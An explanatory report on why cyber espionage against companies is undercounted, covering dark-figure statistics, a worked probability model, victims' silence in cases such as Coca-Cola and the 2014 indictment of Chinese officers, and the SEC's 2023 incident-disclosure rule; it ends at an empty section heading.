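# The dark figure of cyber espionage: correcting intrusion counts for victims who do not disclose

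## What the dark figure is, and where an intrusion drops out of the count

Cyber espionage is the covert theft of secrets through computer systems, typically by a state's intelligence service or by hackers who work for one. Companies are targets as well as governments, because a foreign state may want a chip design, a bidding strategy or a product's source code. A compromise occurs when an attacker gains unauthorised access to the victim's systems, so a failed attempt is not a compromise.

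Nobody holds a complete list of compromises. Public counts draw on what victims, security firms, journalists and governments have published, so they omit intrusions that nobody noticed and those that victims noticed but kept to themselves. A 2025 report by the US National Academies, which *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites, concluded that comprehensive and reliable figures still do not exist even for cybercrime in general, much of which victims notice through a ransom demand or an emptied account. Espionage is even harder to count because a careful spy copies data without removing it, so the victim may not notice.

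The dark figure of a count is the number of events that took place but do not appear in it. *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) defines the dark rate as the dark figure divided by the total number of events. If 50 compromises took place and a list contains five of them, the dark figure is 45 and the dark rate is 90%. Both numbers depend on which count is used, since an intelligence agency may know of a compromise that no newspaper has reported.

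### The idea in criminal statistics

Criminologists faced this problem first. Ledebur's *Knowledge of the unknown* (2021) traces awareness of undiscovered crime to German territories around 1800, where it grew out of the investigation of itinerant thieves and vagabonds. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet put the problem in statistical form in *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831, English translation 1984). Working from the new French court records, he conceded that he could observe only "crimes known and judged out of an unknown sum total of crimes committed". He therefore assumed that the ratio of known to unknown crimes was nearly fixed. Without that ratio, he wrote, everything anyone had so far concluded from crime statistics would be false and absurd.

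As evidence, Quetelet pointed to the regularity of the records. Each year between 7,000 and 7,300 people came before the French criminal courts, which convicted 61 in every 100. The inference is weak, since police and courts with a steady capacity would produce steady numbers whatever the amount of crime. Quetelet also recognised that the share of crimes that became known differed between offences. He thought that almost every murder comes to light, because people notice when someone disappears, but that the known share of thefts could be very small, because thieves hide, some victims are reluctant to complain, and others do not know that anyone has wronged them. Espionage resembles theft in this respect, and spies try to keep their victims from finding out.

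Later statisticians gave up the fixed ratio. *Discovery of Hidden Crime* (Kivivuori, 2011) traces this change from Georg von Mayr, who observed in 1917 that people's readiness to report crimes varied by place, period and social class, to Thorsten Sellin, who rejected the assumption outright in 1928. (The term "dark figure" came after Quetelet; Shigema Oba, a Japanese prosecutor, coined the German *Dunkelziffer* in a 1908 dissertation.) Sellin also proposed a rule of thumb that a crime rate becomes a worse index as more procedural steps separate the record from the crime. Police records are a better guide than prosecutors' records, which are better than court and prison records. By that rule, a company's public statement about an intrusion is a poor index, because it usually follows a technical investigation and legal advice.

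Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, held that how a new source of crime data selects events matters more than how much hidden crime it reveals. Victim surveys, police registers and court records each capture a different set of events, and none is a random sample of the whole. The same problem affects cyber espionage, because much of what scholars know about it comes from reports by commercial security firms. *A tale of two cybers* (2020) describes the result as a truncated sample of cyber conflict. The firms look at only some threats and publish on only some of those, favouring sophisticated attacks on prominent victims. Civil society groups, which cannot pay for high-end defence, are left out. That evidence concerns activists rather than businesses, but small companies that are not clients of any security firm should also be under-represented for the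 same reason.

### Four levels of an iceberg, and one more

*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) describes how data breaches in the United States become public, using an iceberg with four levels. At the bottom are breaches that the organisation has not detected. Above these are breaches that it has detected but not disclosed to anyone outside. Next are breaches that it has reported to somebody, such as the affected customers or a state's attorney general, but that have not become public. The tip is the breaches that have become public.

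Notification is counted separately from publicity because many breaches disclosed to customers never reach the public lists. In 2014, four states whose attorneys general put notification letters online accounted for about 40% of the breaches on a national list kept by the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), a US non-profit, but were home to only 14% of the country's firms. The comparison overstates the effect somewhat, because the duty to notify depends on where the customer lives, and a letter filed in California can come from a company based in Texas. Still, a gap of that size is hard to explain unless many letters were sent in other states and nobody compiled them.

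The iceberg suits breaches of personal data, where customers need a warning no matter who took their records. Before an intrusion counts as espionage, someone must also recognise the intruder as a spy. If a company finds an unfamiliar program on a server, wipes the machine and logs a routine infection, it has detected the compromise, but the intrusion is not counted as espionage. If the company reports the incident to its customers as an ordinary breach by persons unknown, the case enters the breach statistics but remains part of the dark figure of espionage until an investigator links the program to a foreign service, which may take years or never happen.

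*An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime* (Haverkamp, 2020) divides the dark figure of ordinary crime into a relative part, which surveys of victims and offenders can reveal, and an absolute part, which they cannot. The absolute part contains acts that the people involved do not perceive as crimes, do not remember, or will not disclose even to a researcher. Similarly, a survey that asks companies whether foreign spies have broken in can count only the intrusions that those companies noticed, understood and are willing to disclose.

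### Multiplying the stages

The path can now be written as a product. Let *N* be the total number of compromises for espionage in some period. Then, on average,

public count = *N* × P(detected) × P(recognised, if detected) × P(made public, if recognised)

The product of the three probabilities is the revelation probability, the chance that a compromise passes every stage and enters the public count. The multiplier is one divided by this probability, and multiplying the public count by it gives an estimate of the total number of compromises.

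In this invented example, spies compromise companies 200 times in a year. The victims, or people who alert them, detect half of these compromises. Investigators recognise 60% of those detected as espionage, and 10% of those recognised become public.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Compromises remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took place | – | 200 | – |
| Detected | 50% | 100 | 100 |
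| Recognised as espionage | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Made public | 10% | 6 | 54 |

Six cases are public. The revelation probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3%, so the multiplier is about 33. The dark figure is 194 and the dark rate is 97%. The disclosure probability is the chance that a detected compromise becomes public as espionage. It is the product of the last two rows, 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%.

The final row includes notification, the iceberg's third level from the bottom. If companies tell a regulator in confidence about 24 of the 60 recognised cases, and a quarter of those 24 later become public, the number of public cases is again six. The regulator would then know about four times as many cases as the public.

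The multiplication works even if the stages depend on one another, as long as each percentage is a share of the compromises that passed the previous stage. It is easy to use the wrong percentage. For example, a survey might find that companies publish 10% of all the breaches they detect. That figure would not belong in the table, because the last row covers only breaches already recognised as espionage. Companies may treat those quite differently because they have particular reasons to keep quiet about espionage.

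The public count also can't show why it changed. If six public cases become twelve, spies may have doubled their efforts, or companies may have become twice as willing to publish. Bellert and colleagues note that a case enters the record only when a crime is both committed and discovered, so the record alone doesn't show which of the two changed. The count also varies by chance. With 200 compromises a year, each with an independent 3% chance of becoming public, the public count has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Three public cases in one year and nine in the next would be unremarkable, but multiplying by 33 would give estimates of roughly 100 and 300 compromises.

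Even a correct multiplier can mislead about who the victims are, and the point made by Biderman and Reiss applies here. If the 200 invented compromises are split evenly between large and small companies, and the revelation probability is 5% for large companies and 1% for small ones, five large victims and one small victim become public. The overall multiplier of 33 still gives the right total of 200. Applied to each group, however, it gives about 167 large victims and 33 small ones, when the truth is 100 of each. Anyone who inferred the spies' interests from the public cases would conclude that they favour large companies, although in this example they have no preference.

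### Undetected, withheld and late

"Unreported" intrusions are of several kinds, though commentators often treat them as one. In the invented example, nobody detected 100 of the 194 missing cases, so greater candour from victims would not reveal them. In another 54, the victim knows that a spy got in but has said nothing in public. In the remaining 40, the victim detected the intrusion but did not recognise it as espionage, and so could truthfully report only an intrusion.

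Some of the missing cases are only late. Insurers use the term "incurred but not reported" (IBNR) for losses that have already happened but have not yet led to a claim. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) applies the idea to breaches on the ITRC list. Of the breaches that took place in January 2022, only five were public by the end of that month, 23 by the end of February and 91 by the end of December. A count at the end of January would have included about one in eighteen of the January breaches known by the end of December. An estimate of the dark figure therefore needs to state the date of the count as well as the list it used.

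Xu and colleagues estimate the late cases by fitting a statistical model to the delays seen in earlier months and projecting the pattern forward, a technique known as nowcasting. This can work because those cases eventually become public. Past delays give no information about compromises that will never become public, so the nowcast is not an estimate of all hidden cases. The study also leaves out breaches that took more than a year to surface. That limit is sensible for an insurer setting reserves, but it would exclude any espionage that went unnoticed in a network for longer than that.

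A law that obliges companies to disclose can directly reduce withholding and delay, but not non-detection, because a company cannot report what it does not know. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) similarly treats detection as a technical problem and reporting as largely a regulatory one, since companies gain little from sending bad news to customers and investors. In the invented example, a law that forced companies to disclose every recognised case of espionage would raise the public count from six to 60 and cut the multiplier from 33 to a little over three. The other 140 compromises would remain outside the count. Extending the duty to every detected intrusion, whatever the motive, would make 100 incidents public, but 40 of them would not be labelled as espionage. These figures assume that companies obey the law. When Bisogni and colleagues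 modelled the effect of stricter notification laws across the United States, they allowed that some firms would still conceal breaches they had found.

Part of the delay also comes before the victim discovers the breach, and a legal deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that part. In the notification letters from 2014 that Bisogni and colleagues examined, notice came an average of 102 days after the breach and an average of 44 days after its discovery.

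Notification laws may increase detection indirectly. Supporters hope that fear of publicity will push companies to invest in security, which could also help them detect more intrusions, though whether this has happened is disputed. One victim's disclosure may also help others if it includes technical traces that they can look for in their own networks. In this way, a law might add intrusions to the count that nobody had noticed when it took effect. But the gain depends on what companies do with the information, and the law's wording doesn't show how large it will be.

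### What counts as one

Every number so far assumes that people agree on what counts as a single compromise, but they often disagree when a supplier is breached. For example, a spy service might break into a software company and hide a back door in an update that 300 customers install. The spies use the back door to enter 40 of those customers' networks. Ten of the 40 remove the spies, who then get back in by another route.

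This incident counts as one campaign, meaning one coordinated operation. It has 41 victim organisations, the supplier and the 40 customers, and 51 separate intrusions, because ten customers suffered two. A stricter analyst might count 301 victim organisations, on the grounds that a working back door is unauthorised access even if nobody uses it.

Suppose only the supplier discloses the breach. The dark rate is then zero if we count campaigns, because the one campaign is known, and 98% if we count organisations, because 40 of the 41 victims are missing. Both figures are correct, but omitting their units makes them seem contradictory. Mixing the units is worse, because applying a multiplier estimated for organisations to a list of campaigns gives neither the number of campaigns nor the number of victims. Supplier breaches also violate the assumption in the probability calculation above that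 each compromise becomes public or stays hidden independently of the others. If the supplier names its affected customers, 40 cases become public at once.

Grouping already affects the lists in use. Bisogni and colleagues collected 430 breaches from the letters that the four states had published for 2014 and found 311 of them on the ITRC list. They attribute the gap partly to the ITRC grouping smaller breaches together, and partly to its entering some breaches under 2013 when the letters went out in 2014. Compilers also find different cases, even among breaches that are already public. For 2014 the ITRC recorded 783 breaches in the United States, while the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a similar organisation with broadly similar rules for inclusion, recorded 330.

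## Why espionage victims stay silent

A company has limited power to keep spies out or to notice them once they are in, but it can usually decide for itself whether to tell the public. Five features of espionage favour silence:

1. The thief copies files and leaves the originals, so nothing stops working.
2. The files are mostly designs, plans and internal messages, while laws on warning customers cover the customers' personal data.
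3. The harm comes late, if it comes at all, and is hard to value.
4. Disclosure may bring lawsuits, a lower share price and trouble in the attacker's home market.
5. A spy has no wish to publish the stolen files, whereas an extortionist threatens to do so.

The argument comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *D* be what a company loses by disclosing, *C* what it loses if it keeps quiet and someone else exposes the intrusion, and *q* the chance of such exposure. On average, silence is cheaper when

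*q* × *C* < *D*

Suppose disclosing a theft would cost a company $10 million, and having it exposed later would cost $50 million. Silence is then cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. Exposure is less likely when the spies break nothing and publish nothing. It also costs less if no law required a notice and nobody can value the loss, because critics will struggle to show that the company hid something it had to reveal. This comparison leaves out everyone else, including investors who would have liked to know and other companies that the same spies are robbing.

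### A theft that breaks nothing

On 15 March 2009, FBI officials told Coca-Cola that hackers were stealing files about its $2.4 billion bid for China Huiyuan Juice Group. Bloomberg News reported the case three years later, using an internal company document and three people familiar with it, in a story reprinted by Treasury & Risk (2012). A month before the FBI's visit, an executive in the company's Pacific Group had clicked on a link in an email that seemed to come from a colleague. The link installed hostile software, and the intruders returned daily for at least a month to copy emails and collect passwords. Three days after the visit, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the bid on antitrust grounds. Coca-Cola commented on the rejection that day but never disclosed the theft. When the story appeared, the company said it did not discuss security matters, according to the BBC's *Coca-Cola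 'targeted' by China in hack ahead of acquisition attempt*.

Bloomberg's account mentions no outage that customers or investors could have noticed. When BG Group, a British energy company, suffered a large intrusion in 2011, even most of its technology staff did not know about it. Someone who worked on the clean-up said that colleagues at neighbouring desks were unaware of it.

Outsiders can still detect a theft that the victim does not disclose. The FBI knew about the intrusion at Coca-Cola, and researchers monitoring a Chinese hacking group had logs showing the minute it entered an executive's computer at the steelmaker ArcelorMittal. But the FBI kept its knowledge private, and the public learned of the logs only through Bloomberg, more than a year after the ArcelorMittal intrusion.

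### No customers to warn

In May 2014 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of five Chinese military officers, the first US charges against state employees for cyber espionage against US companies. The table combines the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* with details from Insurance Journal's *Chinese Hacking Raises Cyber Attack Disclosure Issue for Companies* (2014).

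| Victim | Alleged theft | Dealings with China at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa (2008) | 2,907 emails and about 863 attachments | Partnership with a state-owned company |
| Westinghouse (2010–11) | Pipe designs for nuclear plants; executives' emails | Building four nuclear plants there |
| U.S. Steel (2010) | Names and descriptions of over 1,700 computers | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers |
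| SolarWorld (2012) | Costs, production data, lawyers' correspondence | Trade litigation over Chinese solar products |
| Allegheny Technologies (2012) | Usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 employees | Joint venture and trade dispute with the same state-owned company |
| United Steelworkers union (2012) | Senior staff's emails on strategy | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices |

None of this is customer data, and most breaches come to light because they involve customer data. Brau, Itkonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Web and Capital Markets*, studied 215 disclosed breaches at companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Of these, 127 first surfaced in reports to state attorneys general and only 44 in filings with the SEC. Many states require companies to notify the attorney general when a breach affects enough residents.

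Listed companies also have a duty to their investors, no matter whose data the thief took. The SEC's staff advised in 2011 that a theft of intellectual property could be important enough to disclose. Yet Alcoa, Allegheny and U.S. Steel had not told investors about the thefts in the indictment. Alcoa and Allegheny said the incidents were not "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. U.S. Steel declined to comment.

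Alcoa was only partly silent. Its annual filing for 2013 acknowledged past breaches "in which information was taken", but gave no date and did not mention China. A reader could have learned from the filing that Alcoa had been compromised, but would have had no basis for counting the case as espionage.

### A loss that nobody can price

It is still unclear whether the theft from Coca-Cola did any damage, because the ministry might have blocked the $2.4 billion acquisition even without the stolen files. Security researchers told Bloomberg that victims sometimes know little about what intruders took, and less about how they used it. Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former US homeland security official, said that "all of the ambiguities stack the deck against disclosure" and that most companies do not consider an intrusion important enough to require it.

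National totals are no more certain. In *The Scope of the Problem*, Segal reports academic estimates of annual US losses from $2 billion to $400 billion or more. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* estimates that espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in 2023–24, and describes this figure as an underestimate.

The loss from an intrusion is hard to value but can sometimes be estimated, though a company that prefers silence has little reason to try. In June 2012 Jonathan Evans, then head of Britain's security service MI5, said that an intrusion had cost a major London-listed company £800 million, partly by weakening its position in contract negotiations. Evans did not name the company, so its investors could not act on the figure. Jacob Olcott, who had led the congressional review behind the SEC's 2011 advice, wanted the companies in the indictment to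 show evidence that they had thoroughly assessed the damage.

Hillary Sale, a law professor, cautioned at the time that nobody yet knew "what they knew and when". Some victims may have stayed silent because they did not grasp the damage until much later. That explanation fits Allegheny poorly, since its spokesman said the company had considered the incident and decided it was not material.

### What disclosure may cost

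More than a dozen corporate security managers told Bloomberg that companies feared for their reputation and share price. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the accounting scholars Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne add lawsuits to these concerns, saying they follow disclosure almost automatically. Companies usually explain their silence by calling an attack immaterial, but the scholars suspect the real reason is fear of lawsuits.

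The threat of lawsuits is probably weaker in espionage cases. Much of the litigation over breaches concerns personal information, so when spies take no customer data, the victim does not have to send notices and fewer people have a reason to sue. Investors could still sue, but they would have to show a loss that the company itself may be unable to measure.

The evidence that victims stay silent because they fear the attacker's government is circumstantial. Coca-Cola needed a Chinese ministry's approval, and Alcoa, Westinghouse and Allegheny had business with Chinese state-owned companies when they were hacked. A public accusation could have put that business at risk, though none of them gave this as a reason. But U.S. Steel was already fighting Chinese steelmakers in trade cases, and it stayed just as quiet. It had less goodwill to lose in China, so other motives must have been enough to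 keep it silent.

Google, by contrast, detected a theft of its intellectual property in mid-December 2009 and announced it on 12 January 2010. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) called this an "unusual step" and justified it by citing the implications for security and human rights and a wider debate about freedom of speech. The company had evidence that the attackers were after the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, so it had users to protect. In the same statement, it said that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing the service. That decision already put its Chinese business at risk, so Google had less to fear from naming China as the source of the attack, and the attack helped to explain the decision.

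Few victims are in that position. Google had also found that the same attack targeted at least twenty other large companies. It was notifying them privately, and its statement named none of them.

### How spies' victims come to light

Some hackers reveal their own thefts. Those who stole millions of encrypted passwords from LinkedIn posted them online to get help cracking them, and the company then acknowledged the breach. A spy who published stolen data would prompt the victim to change its plans and passwords, which would make the stolen information less useful.

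The companies in the indictment show that someone else may still reveal the secret, but slowly. The thefts became public almost six years later for Alcoa, about four years later for U.S. Steel and two years later for Allegheny. By then the executives who had chosen silence might have left, and late exposure does less damage if investors see the theft as old news. The delay therefore lowers *C* as well as *q* for the executives deciding whether to disclose.

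### Share prices after withheld attacks

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) tests whether companies withhold the worse news. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. An attack counted as withheld if the company had known of it for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider discovered it. The table gives average share-price changes relative to the market, measured from the day before the news.

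| How the attack came out | Cases | To 3 days after | To 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Company withheld it, outsider found it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Outsider found it, company treated it as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls after withheld attacks are statistically distinguishable from zero. This could mean that companies hide the more damaging attacks, or that investors punish concealment. Two other measures weakly support the first explanation. Withheld attacks scored 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, against 4.32 for disclosed ones. Companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but there were only 32 estimates across both groups.

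Amir and colleagues explain the pattern with a 1985 model by the economist Ronald Dye. When investors hear nothing from a company, they mark its shares down by the probability that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. A manager who cares about the share price then discloses an attack only if the true loss is smaller than that markdown.

The study takes 3.56% as the average loss from hidden attacks. It assumes that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would reveal, which makes that largest loss twice the disclosed average, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives about 40%. If investors see a 40% chance that a silent company is hiding an attack, they mark its shares down by about 1.4%. A manager would therefore gain by disclosing an attack that would cost 1%, but not one that would cost 5%.

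The 40% is the level of investor suspicion at which companies start to benefit from disclosing an attack, not the share of attacks they disclose. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that the hidden attacks outsiders found are typical of those nobody found, and because the true value of the 0.72% it doubles could be zero.

Most of the sample is not espionage. In 206 of the 276 cases, the intruders reached confidential data such as card numbers, medical records or passwords. A category of 58 cases combines thefts of intellectual property with attacks that shut down services. The model's reasoning still applies to espionage. Investors seldom have reason to suspect a spy inside a particular company, so they barely mark down its shares for staying silent, and managers gain by withholding all but the most trivial thefts.

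Managers can also profit personally from silence. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading around attacks that firms had not disclosed. Managers were less likely to trade on the information before disclosing it where state law clearly required a report.

### Stolen data on the dark web

Brau and colleagues looked for undisclosed breaches using records of offers to sell companies' data on the dark web, a part of the internet that users reach through software that hides their identity. The records cover companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2020 to early 2025. They come from Cyber Intelligence House, which sells dark web monitoring and employs two of the study's five authors.

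Offers were about 36% above a company's baseline in the 24 weeks before it disclosed a breach. In the median case, they peaked 16 weeks before disclosure. The study then searched for similar bursts with no disclosure and found 245, which it called "shadow breaches". To qualify, offers had to be more than three standard deviations above the company's average in at least three of four consecutive weeks, with no disclosed breach within a year.

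Of the 326 bursts of dark-web activity that met the test, 245 (75%) went undisclosed. Comparing those 245 with all 215 disclosed breaches would put the undisclosed share at roughly half, but only 81 of the disclosed breaches had enough dark-web activity to meet the same test. The 75% figure probably overstates concealment, because sellers sometimes advertise old or non-existent data and some companies will not have known of the breach.

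The study also suggests that share prices may fall little after disclosure partly because some traders already know about the breach. For the 81 disclosed breaches with a clear burst of offers, shares fell 5.25% in the five weeks after the burst began but only 0.75% after the company's announcement, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If some traders do know early, silence protects the share price less than managers hope, at least when thieves are selling the data. The method would miss thefts by spies who keep the files for a government, because those files are never offered for sale.

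### How many tell anyone

The law firm Alston & Bird summarises the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, an annual survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). After a breach, 81% of businesses informed their directors or trustees, but only 40% reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the business. Statistics Canada found that 13% of affected Canadian businesses reported incidents to the police in 2023, up three percentage points from 2021.

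Even the 40% overstates what the public learns, since a report to an outside body may never be made public. The British survey also measures openness about the kind of incident that is hardest to hide, because its question concerns the most disruptive breach. A company that had suffered both a jammed server and a silent theft of designs would probably answer about the server.

### Investigations that leave no report

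A US company that finds an intruder often turns to a lawyer, who then hires the technical investigators. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, trace this habit to two rules of US law. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold from opponents in court any communication with its lawyer made for legal advice. Work-product immunity does the same for material a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Both rules may cover the work of investigators hired by the lawyer, but a company can forfeit this protection for a document by showing it to a third party. After a 2020 ruling over a breach at the bank Capital One, many lawyers also stopped trusting courts to uphold the protection.

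The safest course is then to write no report. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, 23 of them with lawyers. None of the 23 always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said that they normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases. Lawyers also routinely refused to give written material to insurers, regulators and the police.

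This could hide espionage because the company has less to publish and investigators elsewhere have less to compare. Attributing an intrusion to a foreign service often depends on matching technical traces from several victims. One lawyer complained that opposing counsel would not share such traces.

It is unclear how strongly the practice affects espionage cases. Lawyers fear lawsuits most when a breach exposes personal data, and one said that the only time to commission a full report was when the intruders had taken no personal information that the client had to disclose. Some espionage cases may therefore be better documented than ordinary breaches, though still in private. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews like theirs cannot establish how common a practice is, and they did not speak to companies' in-house general counsel. The secrecy also predates the 2020 ruling. In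 2012, Bloomberg's sources described companies that made consultants destroy documents and erase hard drives when they finished their work.

### Warnings in confidence

The FBI's visit to Coca-Cola is one of the few government warnings whose details have leaked. Officials sometimes hint that they know of many more victims. Evans described the £800 million loss without naming the company, and when the US charged the Chinese officers in 2014, FBI Director James Comey said there were "many more victims" than the six in the indictment.

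Agencies have reason to warn victims privately, since publicity could show the spies how they were found, and companies might be slower to cooperate if a call from the FBI led to news coverage. But a private warning does not normally forbid the company to disclose the intrusion. Investigators can ask a victim to delay disclosure while they work, but Amir and colleagues found no such request in any of their 47 withheld cases.

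Warnings therefore raise the detection probability without necessarily adding to the public count. In the invented example of 200 compromises, victims detected 100, and six became public as espionage. Suppose the government privately warns 20 more victims and all of them keep quiet. Detection rises from 50% to 60%, while the disclosure probability falls from 6% to 5%. Anyone who saw only the disclosure probability might conclude that companies had become more secretive, even though it fell because the government had warned more victims.

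### Which victims the public sees

Amir and colleagues found that companies that disclosed attacks were larger than those that withheld them, with a median market value of about $12.9 billion against $5.9 billion. The disclosers also had more stock analysts following them and had reported fewer weaknesses in their financial controls. High-technology companies made up 22% of the disclosers and 9% of the withholders. Brau and colleagues also found that larger companies were more likely to disclose, as were technology companies, though the evidence for the latter was weaker. They estimated the probability of disclosure at 42% for companies whose annual reports mentioned monitoring for cyber threats and 14% for the rest.

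Some of these differences may arise more because certain companies detect more intrusions than because they are more willing to disclose them. A technology company is better equipped to find an intruder, and a company that monitors the dark web is more likely to learn that its data is for sale. Either way, large, well-run technology companies are overrepresented in the public count. Both studies cover only listed companies. A private start-up has no public shareholders to inform and no stock analysts asking questions, so it probably discloses less than even the smaller companies in these samples.

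Cases exposed by outsiders are also a biased sample. Federal prosecutors in western Pennsylvania brought the 2014 case, and both U.S. Steel and Allegheny have their headquarters in Pittsburgh. The number of metals companies in the indictment may reflect where the prosecutors worked as much as what the spies wanted. Several of Bloomberg's cases came from the logs of a single hacking group that researchers had been able to watch.

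Differences in what was stolen probably cause the largest distortion. Notification laws make many thefts of customer data public, but they do not cover trade secrets. A multiplier estimated from all kinds of breaches would therefore underestimate thefts of trade secrets, just as the single multiplier of 33 underestimated the number of small victims in the invented example of large and small companies.

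## What the SEC's 2023 incident rule changed

Until 2023, a listed company's duty to tell investors about stolen secrets was vague. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, had published guidance in 2011 and 2018 on how its general disclosure rules might apply to intrusions, but none of those rules mentioned intrusions. Its staff found that companies had omitted some incidents from their filings that the press had already reported.

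On 26 July 2023 the SEC (2023) adopted a rule that added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, the public notice that listed companies file after an important event. Companies must use Item 1.05 to disclose any cybersecurity incident they judge to be material. The rule could reveal thefts that no notification law covers, but this depends heavily on how companies judge materiality.

### Who must report, and when

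The rule covers companies that file regular reports under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, including those with shares on a US exchange. About 7,300 of them use the forms for domestic companies and had to comply from 18 December 2023, or from 15 June 2024 if they were small. Another 1,174 foreign companies need only give the SEC the information about a material incident that they have already disclosed abroad, to a stock exchange, or to their shareholders. The rule does not cover most privately held companies, including AI developers that have not listed their shares.

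The SEC defined an incident broadly. A series of related intrusions counts as one incident, so a company cannot dismiss each of a spy's repeated intrusions separately. The definition also covers systems that a company uses but does not own, such as a cloud service. When spies breach a supplier, the supplier and each of its customers must judge the effect on their own investors. All, some or none of them may have to file.

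After discovering an incident, a company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. If it is, the company must file within four business days of that decision. The SEC had first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but softened the wording after companies complained that it would rush them. It still gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's meeting or rewriting internal procedures to gain time.

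The US Attorney General can postpone a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Other agencies can ask the Attorney General to do this but cannot grant a delay themselves. The table uses the example of a hypothetical company that discovers a spy in March 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 3 March | The company discovers the intrusion |
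| Monday 17 March | It decides that the intrusion is material |
| Friday 21 March | Its filing is due |
| 20 April | Latest date after a first delay of 30 days |
| 20 May | Latest date after a second delay of 30 days |
| 19 July | Latest date after a final delay of 60 days, for national security in extraordinary circumstances |

Any delay beyond that needs a special order from the SEC. If the company had decided on 17 March that the intrusion was immaterial, it would have had nothing to file.

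### The judgement of materiality

Under US Supreme Court decisions, a fact is material if there is a substantial chance that reasonable shareholders would consider it important, or if it would significantly change the "total mix" of information that investors have. The SEC added that companies should resolve doubts in investors' favour.

Several passages in the SEC's explanation of the rule support disclosing espionage. The SEC declined to set a dollar threshold because unquantifiable harm may still be material. It listed damage to a company's competitiveness among the effects to consider. It also said that a company whose "crown jewels" were affected might know enough to call the incident material long before its investigation ended.

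The rule set a deadline and a form for disclosing material incidents, but companies still decide which thefts are material. The SEC declined to define materiality separately for cybersecurity, so the earlier legal threshold still applies. Alcoa and Allegheny cited that threshold when they explained why they had not told investors about the thefts in the 2014 indictment, and both could give the same explanation today.

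Whether a theft is material also depends on the company's size. A theft that costs $50 million takes 5% of the value of a company worth $1 billion, but only 0.05% of the value of one worth $100 billion. Large companies have more secrets worth stealing, and they can more easily conclude that losing one would not matter to a shareholder.

### What the notice must contain

The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact. If it does not yet know some of this, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out.

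The SEC's first draft would also have required companies to state whether anyone had stolen, altered or accessed data, and whether the incident was continuing. Some commenters, including investors' advocates, wanted companies to report losses of intellectual property as well. Industry groups objected that detailed notices would help attackers, and the final rule leaves companies to decide whether a theft of data or intellectual property needs mention. Companies may also omit technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response, which makes a notice less useful to other victims looking for the same intruder.

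Neither version of the rule required a company to identify the attacker, so a victim of espionage can comply in full by describing unauthorised access by an unnamed third party.

### The May 2024 statement

At first, many companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents they had not found to be material. *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review by Debevoise, a US law firm that tracks the filings, describes a "flurry" of such notices in early 2024. The companies stated that the incidents had not materially affected their finances or operating results.

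On 21 May 2024, the SEC's staff tried to stop companies from using Item 1.05 to disclose incidents they had not determined to be material. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Erik Gerding (2024), then director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, encouraged companies to disclose such incidents under a different item, such as Item 8.01, which is voluntary and covers "other events". He was concerned that investors would mistake trivial incidents for serious ones if all of them appeared under Item 1.05, but he said that he did not want to discourage voluntary notices. The statement has no legal force, and a company that files under Item 8.01 must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material.

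The staff followed up with 14 letters to companies between 24 May and 26 July. One went to AT&T, which had disclosed under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers. AT&T had not determined whether the theft was likely to materially affect its finances. Debevoise recounts that the staff rejected AT&T's position that an incident could be material without having a material impact to disclose.

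That position is awkward for victims of espionage. Gerding allowed that an incident could be so significant that a company judged it material before knowing its impact, but the company must describe the impact once it knows. A company whose research is stolen may never know the impact. Item 8.01 is then the easier way to disclose the theft, and a company that has decided the theft is immaterial may lawfully stay silent.

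### Counting the filings

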